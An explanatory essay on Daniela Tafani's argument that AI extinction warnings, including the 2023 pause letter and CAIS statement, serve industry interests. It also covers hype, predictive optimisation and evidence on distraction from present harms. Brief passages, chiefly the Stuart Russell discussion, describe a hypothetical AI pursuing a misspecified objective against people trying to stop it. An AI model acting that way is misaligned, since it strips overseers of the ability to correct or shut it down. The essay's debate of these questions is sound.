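# Daniela Tafani's critique of AI extinction warnings and the 2023 open letters

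## Tafani, the two letters of 2023 and her first response

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the risk that AI causes humanity to die out or permanently lose control of its future. Researchers had argued about this risk for years before two open letters brought it to a mass audience in 2023. In March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale dangers from new technology, published what is usually called the pause letter, which called for a halt of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. In May the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit in San Francisco, published the CAIS statement, a single sentence that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

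Daniela Tafani, a political philosopher at the University of Pisa, is one of the critics who think that warnings like these suit the companies that build AI. She argues that the stories companies tell about their products exaggerate what the products can do, draw attention away from the harm they already cause, and help the companies escape laws that already apply to them. She made this argument against the pause letter within days of its publication. It is harder to say how far it applies to the CAIS statement.

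### Her work on AI

Tafani worked on Kant and the philosophy of law before turning to AI. The Università di Pisa's staff page, *Daniela Tafani*, lists her as a fixed-term researcher in the Department of Political Science, where she teaches a course on the ethics and politics of AI. She is also vice-president of the Italian Society of Kantian Studies and a fellow of the Nexa Center, an internet research institute at the Polytechnic University of Turin. One of her earlier books deals with the relation between ethics and law in the twentieth century. She returns to that relation in her work on AI, where she repeatedly complains that companies offer ethics where the law should apply.

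Tafani's main texts begin with a 2022 article in English, "What's wrong with 'AI ethics' narratives". That November, in *Automaticamente illegali*, she presented a proposal by the legal scholars Gianclaudio Malgieri and Frank Pasquale for a presumption of illegality, under which high-risk AI is unlawful until its maker shows that it is justified. In *Intelligenza artificiale e impostura. Magia, etica e potere* (2023), she argued that stories about AI exploit a human weakness for magical thinking and protect the business models of large firms. She has since supported much of what she says about those stories by citing "Sistemi fuori controllo o prodotti fuorilegge?" ("Systems out of control or outlaw products?"), which she published in May 2023. In a law journal article the same year, she attacked predictive optimisation, the use of machine learning to predict what individuals will do and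 to make decisions about them based on those predictions.

Tafani makes the general argument most concisely in a short essay of July 2024, *Le Big Tech e il racconto dell'intelligenza artificiale* (2024). Three months later, in *Articolo Omini di burro* (2024), she announced a piece on generative AI in schools and universities. In May 2025 she released a preprint on private power, *Governi privati e intelligenza artificiale* (2025). Her latest work is an open-access book, *Dieci miti sull'intelligenza artificiale* ("Ten myths about artificial intelligence"), which Milano University Press (2026) announced on 24 October 2026 as an attack on stories that protect a political project of concentrating power.

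### What the letters asked for, and who signed

On 29 March 2023 J. C. De Martin of the Polytechnic University of Turin, writing as jc, copied the pause letter from the Future of Life Institute's website to the Nexa Center's mailing list under the title *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. He listed the first signatories as the leading AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the entrepreneurs Elon Musk and Steve Wozniak.

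The signatories describe a race between AI labs to build "ever more powerful digital minds" that nobody can understand, predict or reliably control. They ask whether we should let machines flood our information channels with propaganda, automate away all the jobs, develop nonhuman minds that might one day replace us, and "risk loss of control of our civilization". The word "extinction" does not appear in the body of the letter.

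They then call on every lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 at once, for six months or longer, and in a way that outsiders can verify. If the labs do not pause quickly, "governments should step in and institute a moratorium". Other AI research could continue. During the pause, labs and independent experts would write shared safety protocols for outside auditors to check. Their requests to policymakers include new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, public money for safety research and "liability for AI-caused harm".

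Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, did not sign the pause letter. David Meyer (2023) reported for *Fortune*, in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers*, that Altman faulted it for lacking "technical nuance about where we need the pause". Two months later, Altman signed the CAIS statement. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), dated 30 May, gives the full text, which is one sentence long. In it the signatories hold that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", along with other dangers to whole societies, and they name pandemics and nuclear war as examples.

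Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also signed, as did Bengio and his fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. Meyer also found Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, and Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, on the list, but not Musk, Wozniak or anyone from Meta. Roose (2023) put the total at more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers in the *New York Times* article *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*. Some signatories came from well outside the industry, including the constitutional lawyer Laurence Tribe and the climate campaigner Bill McKibben.

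CAIS had reasons for keeping the statement short. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) quotes a preamble in which the organisers acknowledge "a broad spectrum of important and urgent risks from AI" and add that people find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe ones. Dan Hendrycks, the director of CAIS, told Meyer that in a longer text the core message can get lost and people might object to small details. Meyer himself thought the lack of detail was a large part of what attracted Altman and Amodei, since the sentence plays up the power of the technology and commits nobody to anything.

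The contrast matters for Tafani's argument because the CAIS statement is a much better candidate than the pause letter for a warning that suits the industry. A pause would have held back the leading labs, and the head of OpenAI criticised the letter that asked for one. The CAIS statement required nothing of its signatories, who included several heads of AI companies. But the pattern of signatures does not establish a motive, since someone who sincerely fears extinction can still think that a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4 is a poor remedy.

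### The exchange on the Nexa list

Tafani wrote about the pause letter two days after De Martin had posted it. By then some criticism of it had appeared on the list. De Martin had passed on comments by the linguist Emily Bender and an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, and one subscriber had complained that the letter fed the hype around the products it was meant to slow. Another subscriber, Andrea Bolioli, was thinking of signing. He compared the situation to a world in which anybody may drive without a licence, nobody knows why cars work, and companies keep selling more powerful ones. He also asked whether there were other useful public initiatives.

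On the morning of 31 March, Tafani replied that it was not hard to find one "less indecent" than the "insulting move" of that open letter. She wrote that its signatories talk about "phantom future risks" as if they had not noticed the real and painful harm they themselves cause by exploiting people, data and natural resources and by releasing deliberately deceptive tools.

Tafani likened the signatories to two characters in Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*. Aunt Sally asks Huck whether a steamboat's boiler explosion hurt anybody. He says no, it killed a Black man, for whom he uses a racial slur. She is relieved, because sometimes people do get hurt. Neither thinks the dead man counts. On Tafani's reading, the signatories can speak of harm as still to come only because they leave out the people already harmed.

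Tafani's account is partly fair, because the letter does not address exploited workers, personal data or natural resources. But the signatories raise propaganda and lost jobs before they get to nonhuman minds, and those concerns are hardly imaginary. Her charge that the signatories cause the harm themselves also fits a company owner such as Musk far better than it fits academics such as Bengio and Russell.

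Tafani also blamed an ideology. She was recommending, she said, an initiative that did not come from "TESCREAL" ideologues. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres coined the acronym for a cluster of seven overlapping movements:

- transhumanism and extropianism, the hope of using technology to lift humans beyond their biological limits
- singularitarianism, the expectation that machine intelligence will soon race past our own
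- cosmism, a vision of minds spreading through the universe
- Rationalism, here an online community devoted to better reasoning and much occupied with AI
- effective altruism, the attempt to work out how to do the most good with limited means
- longtermism, the view that the far future should weigh heavily in moral decisions now

Gebru and Torres trace the cluster back to eugenics, and Tafani follows them in her 2024 essay, where she writes of the "eugenic messianisms" of white billionaires. Such a label may explain where a worry comes from, but it cannot settle whether the worry is justified, and it is a poor guide to who signed the letters.

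Tafani conceded something close to this later the same day. Marco Calamari, who had signed the letter, wrote in jc's thread that a divided camp is bound to lose and that there were few enough initiatives already. She answered that serious people had signed in good faith, including some who fight daily against the fantasy that present systems have general intelligence. She now objected to the letter's likely effects. She wrote that a pause only for systems more powerful than GPT-4 would shut the stable after the oxen had escaped, since ChatGPT and GPT-4 would stay on the market. She also feared that the letter was replacing a real initiative by offering a promise of self-regulation instead of law. She thought Adam Smith's warning against relying on the benevolence of the butcher and the baker also applied to the monopolist.

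The point about GPT-4 is correct, but the one about self-regulation fits poorly with the letter, whose signatories ask for new regulators, legal liability and, if the labs delay, a government moratorium.

She instead recommended an open letter published that day on the website of the law faculty at KU Leuven in Belgium, "We are not ready for manipulative AI – urgent need for action". The letter begins with a recent suicide in Belgium, which it blames on a chatbot. It argues that people form bonds with systems that imitate humans even when they do not want to, so a notice that "this is an AI system" will not protect them. The European Union's AI Act was still a draft, and the original proposal did not class chatbots as high-risk. In the meantime, the letter called for action through data protection law, consumer law and, "if need be", targeted moratoria. So Tafani preferred a text that dealt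 with products people were already using and relied on laws already in force, but she did not object to moratoria as such.

Giuseppe Attardi, of the computer science department at Tafani's own university, answered her about two hours after her first message. In a reply headed *Re* (2023) and signed Beppe, he too rejects the pause letter, but because he wants more AI research. He argues that governments should not make private companies slow down, but should speed AI up with public money for researchers who lack the computing power to stay at the forefront and who could explore directions that companies ignore. He calls a six-month moratorium a "fig leaf" that would not help anyone already shut out of the field. He also opposes a stronger AI Act, because he thinks any regulation will be inadequate while the technology changes this fast. He would instead regulate the dominance of Big Tech,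 citing the harmful effects Tafani had described. He and Tafani agree about who holds too much power, but they disagree sharply about whether the technology deserves public investment or public suspicion. Attardi's position shows that one can distrust both the companies and the letter without thinking that AI is oversold.

### From the pause letter to the CAIS statement

Two weeks later, still in jc's thread, Tafani criticized talk of superhuman minds. She wrote that it leads people to believe we are in the position of Mickey Mouse in *Fantasia*, the sorcerer's apprentice who has called up a force he cannot control, when the real situation is that of the Big Bad Wolf luring the little pigs in order to eat them. The wolf comparison implies that the companies know what they are doing and profit from it, rather than that they have lost control of what they made and could use some help.

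This was six weeks before the CAIS statement. No direct comment by Tafani on the statement has turned up in the list's archive or her articles, so applying her argument to it is an inference. That inference rests mainly on two later texts, in which she names neither letter.

In a talk on 28 July 2023, *Etica dell'intelligenza artificiale e cattura culturale*, Tafani describes "artificial intelligence" as, among other things, a narrative, meaning an idea that people pass on as a story and that sets the assumptions of a debate before it starts. She says this narrative comes largely from science fiction about computers and robots with extraordinary abilities and "apocalyptic tendencies", and she classes it as marketing. A slide on GPT-4 is headed "future risks or real harms?"

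The other is the 2024 essay, in which Tafani accuses billionaires of inviting the public to think about humanity's future instead of its present. She adds that they promise the good of humanity will come from whichever technologies they are investing in at the time. This is a promise of paradise more than a threat of extinction, and she leaves the reader to connect the two. She comes closest to the threat when she writes that the political problem is the misalignment between the interests of the technology monopolies and the public interest, not how to align an artificial mind with human values.

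The inference still seems reasonable, because heads of AI companies signed the CAIS statement, which attributes enormous power to their technology and doesn't call for any law. The inference is weaker for signatories such as McKibben, who has no AI to sell. With that caveat, Tafani's argument, applied to extinction warnings, has three steps, each of which could be right or wrong independently of the others.

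1. Exaggerated capability. Companies gain when the public takes statistical systems for minds. A warning that such systems might wipe out humanity credits them with an intelligence and autonomy that Tafani says they lack, and so it advertises them.
2. Diverted attention. The more the public and politicians worry about a future catastrophe, the less they attend to what the products are doing to people now.
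3. Favourable law. A danger that seems without precedent also seems to fall outside existing law, a belief Tafani calls the myth of the legal vacuum. Regulators who have taken over the industry's view of the problem, which is what she means by cultural capture, then turn to the industry for expertise. The companies end up with self-regulation, or with new rules that suit them, while the laws already on the books go unenforced.

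## How extinction warnings are said to exaggerate what AI can do

A company that warns that its product could wipe out humanity is also telling the public how powerful the product is. The charge that extinction warnings work as advertising draws on Tafani's account of AI hype. In *L'«etica» come specchietto per le allodole* ("'Ethics' as a decoy"), an April 2023 article, she uses the term for exaggerating what AI systems can do by taking examples from the future or from science fiction. She calls it an act of persuasion, mostly for marketing.

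Tafani comes close to calling extinction warnings advertisements, though she does not say so outright. In July 2023, she classed stories about robots with "apocalyptic tendencies" as marketing, following the computer scientists Peter Lewis, Stephen Marsh and Jeremy Pitt. Tafani (2024) still used their description in *Le proprietà politiche dei sistemi di intelligenza artificiale*, a talk of February 2024. The description combines apocalyptic tendencies and extraordinary abilities in one story, so anyone who spreads the story as a warning also spreads its flattering claims about ability.

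The motive for exaggerating comes from investors. Tafani argues in her 2024 essay that venture capitalists can profit from a technology that is not useful or does not even work, as long as people believe that it works until the investors have earned their return, and the company escapes liability for any damage. Her slides from May 2025, *L'insostenibilità dell'intelligenza artificiale*, add a comparison with Tinker Bell, the fairy in *Peter Pan* who fades when the audience stops believing in her. Fear could presumably sustain this belief as well as hope does, since an investor who thinks that a system might take over the world also thinks that it works.

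The pause letter gives this reading some support. In the text that jc posted, the signatories quote a statement by OpenAI about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Tafani defines as AI that can do most of what people can do. OpenAI had written that "at some point, it may be important to get independent review" before training future systems, and the signatories reply, "That point is now." They take a company's forecast about its own products as a premise, but they use it to demand that the company stop, which would be unusual in an advertisement.

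### Automated statistics and magical thinking

Tafani considers machine learning to be automated statistics without intelligence. A machine learning system builds a model from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer, and repeatedly adjusts the model to reduce the difference between its output and the expected result. She grants that this has brought "genuine" progress in generating text, recognising faces, searching images and identifying music.

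In the April 2023 article, Tafani attributes progress in AI to three shortcuts that the computer scientist Nello Cristianini described. Developers settle for correlations where they used to look for causes. They gather existing data in bulk without paying anyone to curate it. They also replace what they want to measure with something easier to measure, such as clicks. These shortcuts make the systems opaque and brittle, and can lead them to react to irrelevant details. She concludes that people should use such systems only where mistakes are tolerable.

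In *What's wrong with "AI ethics" narratives*, Tafani (2022) argues that so many people see a mind in AI because of three habits of magical thinking.

The first is animism, the tendency to treat a machine as if it were alive. Her main example is ELIZA, a program that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s. Its best-known version imitated a psychotherapist by using a few simple rules to turn the user's own sentences into questions. Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him work on it for months, yet after a few exchanges she asked him to leave the room. He concluded that even educated people attribute "enormously exaggerated" powers to a technology they do not understand, and that the public will make decisions about it on that basis. Drew McDermott complained in 1976 that even his fellow AI researchers misled themselves by giving pieces of code names like UNDERSTAND.

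The second habit is to show an effect while hiding what it takes to produce it, as a conjuror does. Companies talk about data, algorithms and computing power but leave out the minerals, energy and human labour. Amazon named its marketplace for online piecework Mechanical Turk, after an eighteenth-century chess machine with a man hidden inside. The 2025 slides also include Amazon's shops without tills, which reportedly needed 1,000 people to review video of the customers.

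The third is the belief that one can predict what each individual will do. Tafani compares it to astrology, which also combines refined mathematics with the superstition that every connection means something, whether or not one thing causes the other.

Animism matters most to extinction warnings, because people who take a machine for a mind can also believe it has intentions, including hostile ones. The conjuror's move of hiding the workers behind a system also supports the warnings, because it makes the system look more autonomous. The belief in prediction has much less to do with extinction, and companies use it to sell software to courts, banks and employers.

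### The fallacies

In a July 2023 talk, Tafani listed two fallacies about AI. A longer version of the talk, in *Etica* that September, listed three.

Tafani takes the term "fallacy of AI functionality" from Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues. It is the assumption that any product labeled "AI" works. Buyers do not ask whether there is a scientific basis for inferring what they want to know from the data. The fallacy of examples from the future or from fiction is to support a claim about present systems by citing abilities that no system has yet.

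The "first step" fallacy, a term from the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, is the mistake of treating a limited success as the start of a continuous path to general intelligence. His brother Stuart compared this to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. Tafani applies the comparison to language models. She thinks people who admit that a model does not understand but expect understanding to come next are as wrong as those who infer understanding from a relevant answer, because producing text is not a step towards understanding it.

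These are real errors, and salespeople exploit them. But they are more typical of sales pitches than of forecasts. It is a mistake to say that ChatGPT has a mind because a future system might have one, but a warning that future systems may be dangerous has to use examples from the future. The signatories of the pause letter were mostly giving that kind of warning, since they asked for a halt to systems more powerful than GPT-4. The "first step" fallacy is the more serious charge against them, because their fear does depend on continued progress. Dreyfus's monkey example shows that progress may run out, but it cannot show at what point.

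### Predictive optimisation

Tafani's best evidence concerns predictive optimisation. Courts use it to judge whether a defendant will reoffend, employers to guess who will work hard, and schools to assess pupils by their predicted grades.

In outline, the system uses records of people in the past to calculate how often an outcome followed a particular combination of traits. It scores a new person with the same traits based on that frequency, and somebody acts on the score if it is high enough. Two people with identical records get identical scores, even if they differ in ways that aren't recorded.

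This is why Tafani says that such systems discriminate by construction. They sort people into classes and assume that members of a class will behave alike. The law protects some of these classes, such as those based on race or sex. Others are groups that no legislator would have thought of, and in *Etica* she mentions dog owners, sad teenagers and video game players. A borrower may pay more interest because he buys the same brand of beer as people who defaulted. A job applicant may lose out because the video she submitted shows a white wall behind her instead of a bookcase.

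In the April 2023 article, Tafani takes an example from Dan McQuillan's book *Resisting AI* about an overdose risk score meant to identify patients who may misuse opioids. A vet prescribes similar drugs for the dog of a patient with a documented need for opioids. Vets customarily write prescriptions in the owner's name, so the dog's medicine counts towards the patient's record. The patient then resembles people who collect opioids from several sources, so the score rises and the patient may be refused the drug. The system also classes victims of sexual abuse as at risk, and they too can lose their treatment.

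Removing the vets' prescriptions from the database would help the dog owner but not the victim of abuse, because her record contains no error. People with her history may really overdose more often, and the system penalises her for belonging to that group. The two cases together illustrate Tafani's point better than either does alone. Cleaning the data removes mistakes about individuals, but the system still judges them by their group.

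Tafani gives further reasons for thinking that these flaws cannot be repaired. When engineers remove one irrelevant correlation, a model that is free to use any correlation will find another. Some correlations are genuine but give no good reason for a decision. A young defendant is more likely to reoffend than an old one because he has more years left to do it, but we do not regard that as a ground for keeping him in prison. Decisions also help to make the predictions come true, as when the police stop people because people like them were stopped before. Tafani (2024), in *Do AI Systems Have Politics?*, adds that correcting bias misses the problem if the predictions are worthless: "at most, you would have an unbiased system that does not work". She does not expect a human supervisor to help, since the supervisor cannot see how the system reached its answer and will mainly serve as a scapegoat.

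The US Federal Trade Commission made a similar point in February 2023, when it told companies that "we're not yet living in the realm of science fiction", where computers can generally predict human behaviour reliably.

Tafani overstates the case in two places. First, sorting people into classes is discrimination in a technical sense, but any general rule does it, including one that a fair-minded official applies by hand. To show that the sorting is unjust, she must also show that the traits are irrelevant or that nobody can give the person a reason. She can usually show this, but it does not follow from the statistics alone. Second, her comparison with astrology goes too far. She cites a finding by Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues that AI predicts social outcomes hardly better than a manual calculation with a few variables. That is a good reason not to buy the AI. But a simple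 calculation can still get the frequency for a group roughly right, which a horoscope cannot do. Neither the AI nor the calculation gives a reliable forecast for one person.

### General-purpose models and the results of 2026

The 2023 letters were about general-purpose models such as GPT-4, and it is much less clear that Tafani's evidence, such as that on overdose scores, applies to them. In *Etica* she lists language generators, predictive optimisation and self-driving cars together as products that cannot do what companies sell them for. In her 2025 slides she says a product may fail in this way either because it needs a general intelligence that no system has or because the task is impossible for anyone.

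Predicting an individual's life is one of the impossible tasks. Much of what will decide it has not happened yet, so a better model would not help much. Failure at this task is also little evidence of how well a model can write software or prove a theorem. In *From Democratic Control to Generative Risk*, Tao (2026) makes a related complaint about the economist Maximilian Kasy's *The Means of Prediction*, finding its framework still largely shaped by predictive AI. The mistake is easy to make because predictive and generative AI are both called "AI".

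Tafani claims that all AI systems in use, including general-purpose models, are narrow. Her 2025 slides take the definition from a 2019 book by Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis. A narrow system performs one task or a few, and works only when its inputs are not too different from those it has already encountered. The claim was already hard to defend in May 2025, when a single chatbot could translate, summarise and write code, and it was plainly false by the end of 2026.

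AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns how the prime numbers are distributed, and it was probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. The same month, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. This problem, an algebraic relative of P versus NP, had been open since the late 1970s. VP ≠ VNP means roughly that some quantities with a short definition have no short calculation. The standard example is the permanent of a matrix, which looks almost like the determinant, a quantity that is easy to compute. The proofs show that, over ordinary numbers, no method can compute the permanent with a number of additions and multiplications that grows only polynomially with the size of the matrix. Both companies'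 proofs come with versions for Lean, a program that checks every step, so their correctness doesn't depend on anyone believing in the system that wrote them, and the comparison with Tinker Bell doesn't explain them.

ARC-AGI-3 bears even more directly on the definition of narrowness. It is a set of small game-like environments that come without instructions, so players must work out the rules by trying things. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026) launched it in March and reported in *ARC-AGI-3* that people could solve every environment, while the leading models scored under 1%. Eight months later, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. The gap between the two scores shows that performance still depends on the setup,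 but even the lower score is hard to reconcile with the idea that the model works only on what resembles its past experience.

A second claim fails along with the first. Tafani's *Do AI Systems Have Politics?* lists abilities, including logical reasoning, that it says machine learning systems lack and that would require AGI. Even if a model that writes a valid proof is only imitating reasoning, its lack of real reasoning makes no difference to what it can do, and so cannot show that anyone has exaggerated its abilities.

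The "first step" argument is still a valid warning against careless extrapolation, but Tafani's use of it looks bad in hindsight. She thought it was a mistake to expect much wider abilities from further development of the same technology, but wider abilities followed. The people who expected rapid progress in 2023 made a more accurate forecast.

These results don't weaken the case against predictive optimisation, because none of them involves predicting what a particular person will do. AI also still depends on hidden labour and material resources. AGI may still not exist by Tafani's own definition, because most of what people do includes a great deal of physical work. But the results do refute the assumption that whatever is not general must be narrow. The 2025 slides also cite Iris van Rooij and colleagues, who argue that building a human-like mind by learning from data is computationally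 intractable. Even if they are right, a system very unlike a human can still prove theorems that humans had failed to prove for decades.

The results weaken the claim that the 2023 warnings exaggerated where the technology was going, but they do not show that the letters were free of hype. A warning can be accurate and still be good publicity, as when a carmaker cautions buyers about a car's acceleration. The results do not settle whether companies liked the warnings because they helped sell the technology.

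### Whether danger requires a mind

Much of Tafani's argument is about whether AI systems think or understand. The obvious reply is that a system can be dangerous without doing either. Stuart Russell, who signed the pause letter, makes this argument in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). We can predict that a chess program will beat nearly anyone without settling whether it is conscious. Russell worries that a sufficiently competent system will pursue a badly specified objective in the same way, against people who want to stop it. "Objective" here means what the system's behaviour tends to bring about, so the worry does not depend on animism.

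Tafani implicitly accepts part of this. In *Etica*, she says that machine learning systems are no more intelligent than an old washing machine, but the machine in her example floods the house at every wash, which it can do without a mind. In the same talk, she reproduces a list of dangers from OpenAI's report on GPT-4, including the spread of weapons, the discovery of security flaws and "risky emergent behaviours". She presents these under a heading about whether they are future risks or real harms, and does not argue that any of them requires a mind.

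But Tafani's washing machine floods the house because it is broken, and her remedy is to take broken products off the market. Russell's case is about a machine that works too well, and she does not answer it in the texts discussed here. She could fairly say that talk of a program's "objectives" excuses the company too easily, since people chose the objective and put the program to use. That would establish who is responsible, but it would not make the program easier to stop.

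Her choice of fable shows the gap. Tafani (2023), in *[Un'alternativa a] Pause Giant AI Experiments*, preferred the wolf to the sorcerer's apprentice. Yet the enchanted broom in the apprentice's story has no superhuman mind. It fetches water as Mickey told it to, and keeps going after the room floods because he does not know how to stop it. The wolf may well be the better picture of what the companies want, but a company can want to deceive its customers and still not know how to stop a system it has set running.

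## Whether talk of extinction draws attention from present harms

Even an accurate warning of extinction can do harm if it takes attention that other problems need. Tafani raised this objection, the second step of the argument, in her first message about the pause letter.

### The harms on Tafani's list

Some of the harms come from making the systems. In slides from July 2023, Tafani cites the sociologist Antonio Casilli's estimate that between 40 million and several hundred million people do "microwork", small tasks such as sorting and labelling data, often so that a product can pass as automatic. In her 2024 essay, she writes that most of these workers have no rights or protection and that some of the work damages their mental health.

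The slides also draw on a book by Kate Crawford for figures on environmental harm. Refining a tonne of rare earths leaves 75,000 litres of acidic water and a tonne of radioactive waste. Another figure, 300,000 kilograms of carbon dioxide for running a single language model, is a poor guide to ordinary systems because it comes from an estimate for an exceptionally compute-intensive automated search through many model designs.

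Surveillance is central to Tafani's account. In the essay, she describes big technology firms that depend on collecting personal data on a mass scale, often illegally, and on selling governments and companies the promise of profiling people. She thinks governments have come to depend on this too. In 2025, she cited figures from the research group Tech Inquiry showing that more than 98% of what Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet received from the US federal government between 2018 and 2022 came from military, intelligence and police contracts.

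Tafani's list of present harms also includes chatbots and predictive optimisation. In the message that Attardi answered under the name Beppe, she accused the companies of releasing tools that pollute the information ecosystem and manipulate inexperienced users on the companies' behalf. She considers a program that writes "I" and "I'm sorry" deceptive by design. She also complains that companies release unsafe models early and so get the public to test them for free.

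Critics who are impatient with talk of extinction don't all list the same present harms. In their 2023 essay *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues (three academics and a Google vice-president) share Tafani's worry about surveillance but call AI's carbon emissions minuscule compared with those of computing as a whole.

### The economy of promises

Tafani traces the talk about humanity's future, and the billionaires' interest in it, to the way venture capital makes money, drawing on an analysis by the French sociologist Fabien Foureault. A venture capital fund typically buys new shares in a young company and hopes to sell them within three to seven years. The share price depends on guesses about what the company will earn much later, so the fund needs other people to keep believing in that future until it sells. Tafani calls the result an "economy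 of promises", which combines a promise of enormous returns with a promise that the technology will lead to a wonderful world.

Compared with a future that large, the harm to an underpaid data worker in Kenya looks minor. Tafani does not set out the arithmetic, but Richards and colleagues do. They compare the fear of extinction to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because hell would be infinitely bad. If we weigh a danger by multiplying its probability by the harm it would do, and that harm is infinite, any probability above zero outweighs everything else. They reply that nobody sets priorities this way. Societies spend little on deflecting asteroids, for example, because a strike is so unlikely.

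The reply succeeds against arguments that assume infinite losses. But most people who fear extinction from AI think it is fairly likely, so they can make their case with an ordinary expected-value calculation. The dispute about priorities is therefore partly about how likely extinction is.

The economy of promises also explains, at most, why investors talk about the future. It does not show that anyone else has stopped attending to present harms. The claim that they have could mean that the public worries less about these harms, that newspapers and research funders give them less attention, or that lawmakers do. Each version needs different evidence, and one could be true while the others are false.

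### What the public worries about

The best evidence on public opinion comes from three online experiments with 10,800 people. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read five about its immediate risks or five about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in topic but not in style.

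Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. Depending on the study, they judged whether AI could cause an outcome, how likely that outcome was within ten years, and how significant its impact would be. The table gives the effect of the existential headlines. The adjusted P value is roughly the probability of seeing an effect at least that large if the headlines made no difference, corrected for the study's many hypotheses.

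| Rating | Study | Scale | Effect | Adjusted P |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | <0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | <0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
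| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people somewhat more inclined to think that AI could cause a catastrophe. If they affected concern about immediate risks at all, they mostly seem to have raised it. The exception is a drop of 0.42 points in Study 2, where people who had read about the end of humanity thought that biased decisions or lost jobs mattered a little less, as Tafani would predict. The drop narrowly missed the usual 0.05 threshold for significance after correction, and it did not reappear in the larger Study 3. I'd treat it only as a reason to run the test again.

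The experiments are a limited test of Tafani's argument. Participants saw only five headlines, and the control group had already lived through a year of coverage of the two letters. Participants also didn't have to choose between risks, since they could rate every one a nine. Those in Study 3 rated the impact of existential risks about the same as that of immediate ones, which suggests that the ratings are a poor guide to how they would divide a budget.

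The essay *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* nevertheless takes the result to show that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes herself was more careful, saying in a University of Zurich press release only that talk about distant dangers does not automatically make people less alert to current ones.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for groups campaigning for more public involvement in AI policy, came to a similar view of the public. They concluded that messages about extinction had not produced sustained mobilisation. Concern rose more when the message was about jobs, relationships or mental health. If so, extinction warnings are too weak to displace those worries.

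### Newspapers and research money

Evidence about the press is thinner. Hoes and Gilardi cite earlier work on British headlines to support the view that alarmist coverage of AI often takes up existential themes. This shows that the theme was popular, but not which stories it replaced. Google searches are a rough measure of what readers looked for. Searches for "AI ethics" and "algorithmic bias" were higher after the spring of 2023 than in the months between ChatGPT's release and the letters, while searches for autonomous weapons fell.

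Charities also kept funding work on present harms in the first months. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, about four times as much per year. That month it also gave the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Timnit Gebru founded, $1.1 million over two years, having given it $1 million over three years in 2021. In November 2023, ten American foundations announced that they would spend more than $200 million to address AI's present harms.

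These sums rule out a sudden collapse, but they come from a period when interest in all aspects of AI was growing. Groups that work on present harms could have received more money but a smaller share of the total. Foundations also take months to decide on a grant, so a slow change of priorities would not show up by the end of 2023.

Tafani worries more about funding from large technology companies than from foundations. In the July 2023 slides, she says these companies pay for research on AI ethics to influence its results, its theoretical framework and even its tone. In a message to the Nexa list signed Daniela, she recalls that a leading journal would accept her article on ethics as a decoy only if she revised it to bring out AI's positive sides as well. She withdrew it and published it elsewhere. Her account concerns pressure to be balanced and does not involve extinction.

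More relevant evidence comes from Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), who reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found that few consider infrastructure, politics or the power of the big technology companies. This is good evidence that the literature on extinction neglects much of what Tafani cares about. But it cannot show that researchers who write about extinction would otherwise have studied data workers, or that anyone else stopped studying them.

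### Lawmakers

Warnings of extinction did reach policymakers. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to a *Nature* editorial against talk of "AI doomsday", notes that the question had come up in the White House, Downing Street and the European Parliament. Bareis and colleagues argue that this attention came at the expense of regulating present harms. They point out that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the CAIS warning in a speech to the European Parliament in September 2023. They also cite SB 1047, a Californian bill that CAIS helped to draft, which aimed to prevent catastrophes from models more advanced than any yet built.

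Neither example shows that talk of extinction drew attention from present harms. A sentence in a speech takes no time away from other legislation, and the European Union was then completing an AI Act that dealt with many present uses. California's governor vetoed SB 1047. A third example is mistaken. Bareis and colleagues say that the investor Marc Andreessen helped move the existential risk agenda to the centre of American policy, but Andreessen has publicly called the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity a category error.

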